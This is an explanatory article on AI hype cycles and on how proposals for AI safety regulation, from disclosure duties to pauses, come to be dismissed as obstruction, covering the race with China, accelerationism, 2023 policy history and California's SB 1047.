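# AI hype and the dismissal of safety regulation as obstruction

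## What is a hype cycle, and what do advocates of AI safety rules ask for?

A hype cycle is a rise in attention and expectations around a technology, often followed by disappointment. Attention and expectations around artificial intelligence (AI) have risen greatly since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the same period, researchers, legislators and campaigners have proposed safety-focused regulation, meaning rules to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as required testing or limits on the pace of development. Opponents often respond with the obstruction charge, which is the claim that these proposals serve mainly to block or delay progress, whatever their stated purpose. Sometimes the charge is fair, because a badly drafted rule may produce little but delay, and some people who propose rules do want AI development to stop. At other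 times, opponents make the charge instead of answering the argument for a rule. Most of the ideas that help distinguish fair charges from evasive ones are older than the AI boom.

### The Gartner chart and its critics

The phrase "hype cycle" owes much of its popularity to a chart that Gartner, a technology consultancy, sells to corporate clients. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the firm, introduced it in 1995. The chart plots expectations of a technology against time, and the curve climbs steeply, drops, then climbs again more gently to a level stretch. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) comes with the firm's own account of the five phases:

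- Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof.
- Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
- Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters begin to see benefits, and other organisations work out how to adapt the technology to their needs.
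- Plateau of Productivity: the technology goes mainstream.

Gartner puts the usual journey at three to five years and adds that some innovations drop off along the way.

Fenn meant the chart as a warning to buyers. In an interview for the book chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, she described its first version as "an adopter beware type of message". She also worried that a company would wait too long and lose its market, and this concern became more prominent over the years. Clients came to use the chart to time their investments, and they began to see the trough as a good time to invest ahead of competitors, even though it looks like a reason to stay away.

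That use assumes that the curve will turn up again. The research doesn't support treating the curve as a law, whether to argue that a crash in AI is due or that any crash would be temporary. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the patterns varied a lot. Researchers had no theory to explain why hypes take different shapes. How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels interacted, so a failed project may do little damage if people still believe in the wider field.

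A decade later there was still no such theory. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, reviewed the academic work and found it thin. Most of it confirms that hype occurs, usually by counting patents, news stories or online searches. They describe a study of Dutch biofuels by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements of expectation from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they examined. So the surges and slumps are real, at least in some fields, but researchers can't explain why they happen and haven't agreed on how to measure them. Shi and Herniman cite a complaint from Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach*, that the hype cycle's vertical axis sometimes stands for expectations and sometimes for visibility. The difference matters a good deal for AI, since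 a technology can get heavy news coverage because people are afraid of it.

Gartner advertises the chart as "an objective map", but in the legal notice beneath the advertisement it describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

Calling something "hype" also doesn't settle whether expectations are wrong. According to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, the dominant scholarly view is that people can separate hype from substance only in hindsight. The chapter partly disputes this, arguing that industry analysts can judge which promises are better supported, even though they cannot verify a promise about the future. On either view, a boom is weak evidence about the technology itself. AI could be dangerous whether or not it delivers most of what its promoters promise.

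### Promises that become obligations

The sociology of expectations, a branch of social science, studies how forecasts affect the present, whether or not they come true. One of its founding works, Van Lente's (1993) doctoral thesis *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises into requirements, a process later scholars call the promise-requirement cycle. It starts when a researcher or a company makes a broad promise about what a technology will do. Interested funders, users and officials translate the promise into specific demands. The developers work towards those demands, and everyone compares the results with the milestones. Then the cycle repeats. If the results were good, the promise grows and brings in more money. If they were poor, backers may tolerate the gap for a while, or the developers may scale the promise down.

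Van Lente studied this at three scales. Inside the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it. In membrane technology, he saw a community form around something that was still only a possibility. At the largest scale, he used the worldwide race to build high-definition television to study the promise of technology in general in Western culture.

The important step in a hype cycle comes when something a company could do becomes something it must do. Suppose an AI company tells investors that its next model will do the work of a junior accountant. On the first day, it can easily drop the idea. A year later, it has raised money on the claim and hired people to fulfil it, and two competitors have announced the same product, so it now has to deliver by a deadline.

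*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies research on hype to AI that could match people across most intellectual work. It describes hype as over-promising that drives investment and competition, often with a charismatic leader. It also treats hype as something people use in struggles over power, because high expectations offer a temporary opportunity. This goes further than van Lente's cycle, in which a promise can create pressure without anyone intending it.

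### From disclosure to a pause

Advocates of safety-focused regulation propose rules that range from light duties to very heavy ones. Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Kind of rule | What a developer must do | What the rule can hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans or its test results | Nothing directly |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority when a model causes serious harm, or nearly does | Nothing directly |
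| Testing | Check a model for dangerous abilities, alone or with an outside examiner | A release, if the tests must come first |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before it trains or releases a model | Any model without a licence |
| Pause | Stop developing models above some level, for a set time or until some condition holds | All work above that level |

A pure disclosure rule is a light requirement, because a company could comply by publishing a statement that it had run no tests. Any pressure to do more would come from customers, journalists and courts. Incident reporting is modelled on aviation, where authorities collect reports of near misses so that other airlines can avoid crashes. Testing rules vary the most, from having a company run its own tests and file the results to having an outside body run them and barring release if the system fails. The strictest version is close to a licensing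 requirement.

The order is only rough. A licence that arrives within a week would delay a developer less than a test that takes half a year, and a pause could cover only a handful of companies while a reporting duty covered thousands. The order still matters because opponents often argue against the heaviest rule when somebody has proposed the lightest. For example, they object to a bill that would make companies publish their safety plans by saying that a pause would give China the lead. That may be a strong objection to a pause, but the bill does not include one.

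In a stronger version of this reply, opponents argue that a disclosure law creates an office, a staff and a legal definition of which models count, all of which a later legislature could use to build a licensing system. Some advocates say they would like heavier rules in time. The argument still needs evidence that laws grow this way, and it doesn't settle whether disclosure is a good idea on its own.

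### Acting before the facts are in

Many of these disputes stem from a problem of timing called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology who described it in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his statement that early in a technology's life, society can control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become costly and slow. Businesses have by then built around the technology, and people depend on it.

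Each side in the AI dispute can cite half of this dilemma. Opponents of early rules point out that nobody yet knows which harms will occur, so a legislature would be regulating on the basis of guesses. Advocates answer that by the time the harms are certain, rules can no longer do much. Both points are right, and the dilemma does not favour either side.

Collingridge also proposed ways to escape the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling found that scholars cite it far more than they engage with his arguments, including these proposals. His main idea was corrigibility, which means choosing paths on which mistakes are easy to find and correct when foresight is poor. He also advised keeping several technical options open, making technologies more tolerant of error, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. By this reasoning, society can change course more easily with a system of many small units than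 with one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure.

Collingridge's reasoning distinguishes the rules in the table by more than how strict they are. Disclosure and incident reporting restrict very little and produce knowledge while the technology is still young. Licences and pauses impose control while that is still easy, but with less knowledge to guide it. They can also become hard to reverse, which counts against them by his own standards.

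There are two broader, competing attitudes to acting while knowledge is missing. One is the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry". Its best-known official wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992 and which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Precautionary Approach* reproduces. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The case for the principle rests largely on history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* (2020) gives the example of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded the danger because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

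Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, champions permissionless innovation. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he defines it as the view that experiments with new technologies should generally be allowed by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. He defines the rival principle, precaution, less sympathetically, as curtailing or forbidding innovations until their developers prove that they will cause no harm of any kind.

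No developer could ever prove that, and Principle 15 does not require it. The Rio text refers to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The version of the principle that Thierer criticises does exist, however. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences counts at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, not all compatible, ranging from weak versions that no reasonable person could reject to strong ones that would transform regulation. The essay argues that the principle threatens to paralyse. Rules carry their own risks, as when a delay keeps a useful medicine from patients, so a demand to avoid every risk forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

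Permissionless innovation also has a mild form. In *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), Thierer observed that most of its defenders use the phrase as shorthand for "don't rush to regulate". They rarely call for abolishing any law or agency, and many expect governments to keep a role.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in May 2024. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), they place strict precaution and an "innovation principle" at opposite ends of the debate over regulation. The mild versions of these positions are closer together, since both allow government to act against serious harm. They differ over how strong the evidence must be beforehand and who has to supply it. That is a hard question for AI, because some of the harms that most worry advocates have never happened. But it matters much more for some rules than for others.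 Under a disclosure law, a company needs nobody's permission to release a model, so a believer in permissionless innovation could support one without contradiction. A licensing law is harder to reconcile with that belief, because a licence is a form of permission.

### Dismissal and rebuttal

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require developers, before releasing a frontier model, to test whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon and to send the results to a government office.

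One opponent calls this a doomer bill. "Doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He says that the bill's backers have been predicting catastrophe for years, that their donors want AI stopped, and that a country that listens to them will lose the race. Another opponent says that the available tests measure what a model knows about biology, which is a poor guide to what a novice could do with it in a laboratory. She expects each round of testing to delay a release by two months, and she doubts that the office has anyone who can interpret the results. She would prefer a duty to report incidents.

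The first reply is a dismissal because it rejects the proposal by its label, its backers or their motives, without answering the argument for it. Even if everything in the reply were true, a legislator who heard it would still not know whether the tests work. The second is a rebuttal because she makes claims that the bill's sponsors can check. She may be mistaken, and they could change her mind with evidence, such as a trial in which novices attempted real laboratory tasks with a model's help, or proof that testing takes two weeks.

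Politeness doesn't distinguish a rebuttal from a dismissal, and motives are sometimes relevant. If a large AI company lobbies for tests that only a large company can afford, its interest is a good reason to examine what the bill would cost everyone else, but critics still have to do that work. The charge of obstruction can also be a rebuttal. An opponent can show from the bill's text, without mentioning who wrote it, that no model could pass the required tests and that the bill would therefore work as a ban. Advocates of regulation can be as dismissive as their opponents. For example, calling this opponent an industry shill would not answer her point about the tests.

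## How does hype make a request for caution look like obstruction?

A three-month safety test delays a model just as long in a quiet year as in a boom, but during a boom people expect more from the model and companies have more money at stake in its release. Legislators also hear more often that China is about to overtake the United States, or that nobody can stop AI anyway. Any of these beliefs can lead a sincere person to see the test as obstruction, and some of them are partly true.

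### The cost of waiting

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a 2023 manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". On that view, anyone who proposes a three-month test is responsible for the deaths the AI would have prevented in those months. During a boom, people expect AI to do more good, so they also expect a delay to cause more deaths.

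Simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose a rule delays a model by *t* months, and people think the model would bring a benefit of *b* per month. The delay loses a benefit of *t* × *b*. Suppose also that the model has a chance *p* of causing a disaster with a loss of *L*, and that the rule removes a share *r* of that chance. On average the rule averts a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, and it is worth having if that is more than the benefit lost to the delay. Let *t* be 3 months, *r* 20% and *L* 10,000, in any unit.

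| Perceived monthly benefit (*b*) | Chance of disaster (*p*) | Cost of delay | Loss averted | Is the rule worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6 | 20 | Yes |
| 10 | 1% | 30 | 20 | No |
| 10 | 3% | 30 | 60 | Yes |

When the perceived benefit rises from 2 to 10, the rule stops being worth having, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. A legislator who supported it in spring could sincerely call it an obstacle by autumn. But people usually expect a higher benefit because they expect a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous. If that expectation also raises their estimate of the chance of disaster to 3%, the rule is worth having again, so hype can strengthen the case for the rule as well as the case against it.

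People who raise their estimate of the benefit but not of the risk should explain why. They may, for example, think that better models are easier to control, or that most of the benefit will come from narrow medical tools that could not cause a disaster. With a benefit of 10, the rule is worth it only if the chance of disaster exceeds 1.5%, so a fairly small disagreement about risk can change the answer. The rule's design can also change it. At the original 1% risk, the rule would be worth it if the tests took less than two months, or if they removed more than 30% of the danger.

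The arithmetic leaves out a lot. For example, if the public can use a rival's model during the delay, it loses only the difference between the two models, while the company loses sales, so the company's *b* is larger than the public's.

Published estimates of these quantities are mostly guesses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that each extra year of research on making AI follow human intentions might lower the existential risk from AI by about 1%. If that means one percentage point, three months of research would lower the risk by a quarter of a point, close to the 0.2 points that the rule removes in the example. This would be true only if researchers used the time well, which a testing law cannot guarantee. The paper also says that delay could raise the total risk if other new technologies are more dangerous than AI and an advanced AI would help contain them.

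Estimates of how much risk is worth taking differ even more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building an AI far beyond human ability to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who will all eventually die without some great medical advance. In his simplest model, which ignores who gains and who loses, launching such an AI raises their life expectancy even if the risk of catastrophe is as high as 97%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead models a benevolent planner who weighs economic growth against extinction and accepts an immediate, one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. Much of the gap comes from what each model counts as a gain or a loss, and neither number is a measurement of AI.

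The conclusion of Bostrom's paper gives little support to opponents of pre-release testing. For many settings of his models, he finds it best to move quickly until the AI is capable and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Such tests would take place during that pause. He leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake and warns that a complete judgement would have to include other factors. The Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

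An experiment could show whether promised benefits change how people see caution. Researchers could give all participants the same description of a safety test and the same evidence of risk, but give half a modest forecast of AI's benefits and the other half a spectacular one. If the second group called the test obstructive more often, the forecast would be the cause.

### Money already committed

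At the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count for the figure. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta's was more than $800 billion. Leases that had yet to start made up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some of them run for 30 years. The companies report these commitments in different ways, and the total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content deals.

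That money is on top of what the industry has already spent. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that the companies expected to spend another $745 billion in 2026.

Commitments on this scale turn a forecast into an obligation, as in the promise-requirement cycle that van Lente described. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 5% interest to build data centres for its next model. Three months' interest is $1.25 billion, which the company owes whether or not the model is useful. It can earn something from older models in the meantime, but it still has a strong reason to dislike delay, regardless of whether the delay would be good for the public. The pressure is greater when cash is short. According to Stanciuc, the spending has pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses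 bring in.

Many people outside the AI companies have a stake too. Sinha (2025), in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, points out that AI spending supports chip factories and energy suppliers, and that eight of the ten American companies worth over $1 trillion were in the AI business. A power company worker with no opinion about testing models for biological knowledge may still worry about a law that might slow data centre construction. Sinha, however, thinks rules would be good for the economy because they would restrain valuations that cannot last.

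Investment can also weaken the evidence for a rule. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) notes that private laboratories are among those best placed to discover a technology's harms, but that they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a similar pressure on researchers, whose funders expect quick results. Under this "novelty trap", researchers benefit from exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is and playing down doubts about its safety. The people who tell a legislature that there is too little evidence of danger may then be those with the most reason not to look for it.

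A financial interest alone doesn't show that an objection is insincere. A company that believes in AI will invest in it and will also oppose delay, so its spending and its lobbying may both come from that belief. There would be stronger reason to doubt the company's sincerity if it had accepted a kind of test before signing its data-centre leases and rejected the same test afterwards, with no new evidence about the test. There would also be reason for doubt if it fought a duty to publish its safety plans as hard as it fought a licence. Publishing the plans wouldn't delay a release, so the cost of idle data centres couldn't explain the objection.

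### The race with China

The earlier arithmetic leaves out the expected harm of losing the lead to a rival, which is the chance that a delay lets the rival get ahead multiplied by the harm that would follow. If that harm is national defeat, even a small chance can outweigh a large gain in safety. The argument goes wrong when people assume that any rule would lose the lead, even one that delays nothing.

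*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this belief across American politics and industry. When announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws.

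Abiri argues that the case for sacrificing safety regulation to gain speed depends on three false claims: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that getting ahead brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

His evidence on leads comes mainly from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. The American lead shrank even though the United States had roughly ten times China's computing capacity for AI and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

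People who take the race seriously answer that a lead can last because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from China, and customers find it hard to switch. Abiri replies that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 using restricted chips and only $6 million in training costs, though he concedes that the full development cost was probably much higher. His figures have limits. An exam has a maximum score, so the gap between two good models shrinks as both approach it, even if one remains better at harder work. The figures also stop in February 2025, so they can't show how large the American lead is at the end of 2026.

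A short lead could strengthen the case for speed, since a three-month delay might erase it. Abiri's conclusion also depends on a few months' lead being worth little. He accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put great weight on that possibility. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the centre, which he calls recent, as arguing that the leader's advantages compound until nobody can catch up. In January 2025, three of the centre's analysts made a related case that American superiority depends on developing the breakthroughs at home. The disagreement is about whether a brief lead becomes permanent once AI reaches some level of ability, and past gaps between chatbots can't settle that.

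Abiri is less convincing when he argues that good rules speed innovation up. He cites a British scheme that cut the time to authorisation by 40% by having the financial regulator supervise trials of new products. He also cites reforms after which the US Food and Drug Administration's median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Both examples compare one approval process with another, so they are good evidence that a regulator can work faster, but they don't show that approval is quicker than no approval. As early evidence about AI regulation, he offers a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the questions were about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

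*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case from aviation. The odds of a fatal accident on a North American flight were about 1 in 25,000 in 1959. They are now about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the European Union. An industry can evidently become safer and larger under strict rules. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from regulation rather than better engines, or what the rules cost.

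There is evidence that rules slow things down. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that accumulated federal regulation has reduced American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. That figure covers all federal rules, so it is weak evidence about the effect of one law on AI testing. A smaller example from the same work is more useful here because it shows that a rule written for safety can delay a safety improvement. Regulatory barriers have slowed railways' adoption of automated track inspection, which would make trains safer.

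The race argument also tends to assume that only one side accepts rules, but China introduced binding rules for generative AI, including security assessments, in 2023. In January 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, wrote that President Biden's executive order had held back American companies and that China would obviously not do the same to its own. Yet Abiri reports that an assessment held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months. The example rebuts Sacks, but it is also awkward for Abiri because six months is a serious delay. He says elsewhere that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. The Chinese government had also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, apparently to help its industry. China's regulation of AI therefore doesn't mean that it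 would match a new American rule.

Abiri warns that lightly regulated AI will threaten security by spreading disinformation, helping more people make biological weapons and eventually producing systems that nobody controls. Part of this warning is hard to reconcile with his evidence on how long a country's lead in AI lasts. If abilities spread between countries within months, an American rule for American developers can't keep them from an adversary for long. Some of the measures he favours avoid this problem. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which works whichever country's AI helped design the sequence.

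Someone can believe in the AI race with China and still want some rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Someone who sincerely fears losing the lead should want developers to protect their models from theft, since a stolen model could end the lead overnight. They should also object less to disclosure than to a pause, and soften if China agrees to the same limits. An opponent who raises China with equal force against every proposal, including those that would cause no delay, is using the race to label regulation as obstruction. Abiri is open to a similar complaint when he says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, which may be true but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

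### "It will happen anyway"

Opponents of a rule sometimes say it is pointless because nobody can prevent advanced AI. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves of the Open University of Catalonia analyses this claim in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (August 2025). Ordinary hype usually concerns a product, and people find out fairly soon whether it works. He uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which hardly anyone can check in the present. Because these promises have no clear deadline, investment and attention can continue for much longer.

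He traces this to nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about the technology itself: what general AI is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The forecasts he collects show the uncertainty about timing. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2028. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that it could arrive as early as 2026 or much later.

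Such a wide range lets a promoter treat general AI as close when asking for money or freedom from rules, and as distant when asked for results. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this makes the future look unavoidable and any resistance look futile or hostile to progress. A person who asks for even a week-long test then appears to be obstructing progress.

In his paper, he interprets selected statements, mostly by industry leaders, and doesn't measure whether they made anyone give up on regulation. He also mistakenly places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause after a Senate hearing that May. More seriously, he treats general AI as technically infeasible, which many researchers disputed when he wrote and which has become harder to defend since. His account of the rhetoric doesn't depend on that claim, because people can exaggerate how certain a technology is even if it later arrives.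 He also includes predictions of catastrophe in deep hype, a criticism that overlaps with the idea of criti-hype.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a serious reason to think restraint will be hard to sustain. It considers whether governments could stop AI from dramatically speeding up economic growth, and concludes that the incentives to adopt AI are more like those for acquiring nuclear weapons than those for using nuclear power. Many countries have managed without nuclear power, but a state that gives up AI might lose enormous wealth and face a rival with an overwhelming military advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but a poor one for rejecting incident reporting, which leaves a country free to use as much AI as it likes. Strong incentives haven't made controls useless even for nuclear weapons, which most states still don't have.

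The easiest way to test a claim that AI is inevitable is to look at what else the speaker believes. If advanced AI will arrive whatever governments do, it doesn't need subsidies or faster building permits. Someone who calls AI unstoppable when opposing a safety rule, but says it depends on government help when asking for support, is probably using inevitability to avoid debating the rule. The claim is consistent if it means that a national law would stop companies at home while companies abroad carried on. But that is the race argument again, and it needs evidence about how far ahead the domestic companies are and how long the law would delay them.

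### Labels and the speed of news

A politician can call a bill a "doomer bill" within minutes of its publication. Finding out whether the tests it requires would work means reading the text, asking people who run such tests and perhaps waiting for a trial run. There is more AI news during a boom, so by the time somebody has a careful answer, reporters may have moved on to the next model, leaving the label as most of what the public hears about the bill.

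Thais gives reasons to expect this. Journalists often lack the technical background to judge a claim about AI, and researchers complain that news coverage leaves out the details of their work. Researchers also contribute to the problem. The paper that introduced AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, called it "superhuman", and DeepMind's chief executive compared it to an alien that plays chess. After coverage like that, a warning about a specific weakness in one test makes a dull story, and a short, hostile name for the person who gave the warning is easier to repeat.

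But Thais writes about how exaggerated claims spread, not how insults do, so the evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for the effects of money or rivalry. Party politics could produce the same insults at any speed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting everything that newspapers and politicians said about one bill and sorting the objections into insults and reasons. If speed matters, insults should dominate in the first few days and reasons should become more common over the following weeks. Insults should also make up a larger share of the early objections to bills that appear during a boom than to similar bills in a quieter year.

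## How did governments and companies turn against AI safety rules between 2023 and 2025?

The AI boom was already under way in the spring of 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for rules. Two years later, the American government was promising to remove rules. Sam Altman, who had suggested that the Senate consider licensing AI models, now told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Financial pressure, rivalry and political opposition all grew in between, and the order of events helps to distinguish these causes.

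### Requests for rules in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months so that laboratories and outside experts could write shared safety protocols. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

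The signatories described the pause as "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race", and they also asked for lighter measures, such as audits and watermarks. But they wanted the protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. This is close to the demand for proof of safety that Thierer attributes to believers in precaution. A footnote supports the wording with an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much lower standard. No laboratory is known to have paused in response.

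Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that government intervention would be critical, and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some level of ability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also proposed an American or global agency for AI (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023).

Senators from both parties were receptive. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation" and that Congress had failed to act in time on social media. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted narrower rules that applied to particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She said there was no need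 to "slam the brakes on innovation". California's governor made a similar argument sixteen months later.

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the other signatories and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The statement proposed no rule, so an executive could sign it without committing the company to anything.

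President Biden signed the first substantial American measure on 30 October. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens by stating that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It required companies to notify the government and share their safety test results if they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had needed at the time. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

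Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI and Meta recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on safety testing. The government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models and do research. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

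In *The Threat of "AI Safety" to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the new institutes and Biden's order on a "small, influential, and well-financed lobbying effort". Some of his arguments can be checked, such as his argument that research shows AI-assisted biological weapons are unlikely. But he also writes that the lobby had begun to slow AI development, without naming a model or product it had delayed. The order was new when he wrote, and it mainly required developers to provide information.

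### The accelerationists

Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Marc Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which compared blocking life-saving AI to murder. It also listed enemies, which Andreessen described as bad ideas rather than bad people, including existential risk, the precautionary principle, "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Someone who accepts the list can reject a proposal just because its backers use one of those phrases.

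The manifesto drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the best-known founder of e/acc, who posted as Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Followers of e/acc hold that technology and intelligence grow through something like a law of nature, so trying to slow that growth is harmful and futile. They call people who try to slow it "decels", short for decelerationists.

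This combines the claim that delaying AI causes deaths with the claim that AI will arrive anyway, and the two are hard to reconcile. If nobody can slow AI down, then the people who want to slow it down aren't causing any deaths. To be consistent, an accelerationist would have to say that rules can delay AI but can't prevent it.

It is hard to show that an online movement changed any law, but the lobbying is easier to trace. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay by a member of the AI safety community, describes a large team of lobbyists working for Andreessen who were spreading the claim that researchers had "resolved" interpretability, the problem of explaining how a model arrives at its answers. The claim was relevant to regulation because a regulator has less to fear from a system that its makers understand. But it was false, since researchers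 could explain only small parts of what a large model does.

### What California's bill required

The longest public argument over a single safety rule was in California in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, and both houses had approved the final text by 29 August.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, meaning training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from adjusting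 them for inflation.

The bill's central term was "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a lightly supervised model whose acts would be serious crimes if a person committed them. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

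| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with secrets removed |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards |
| Within 30 days after release | Send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance |
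| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General |
| Every year | Review the safety plan and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor |

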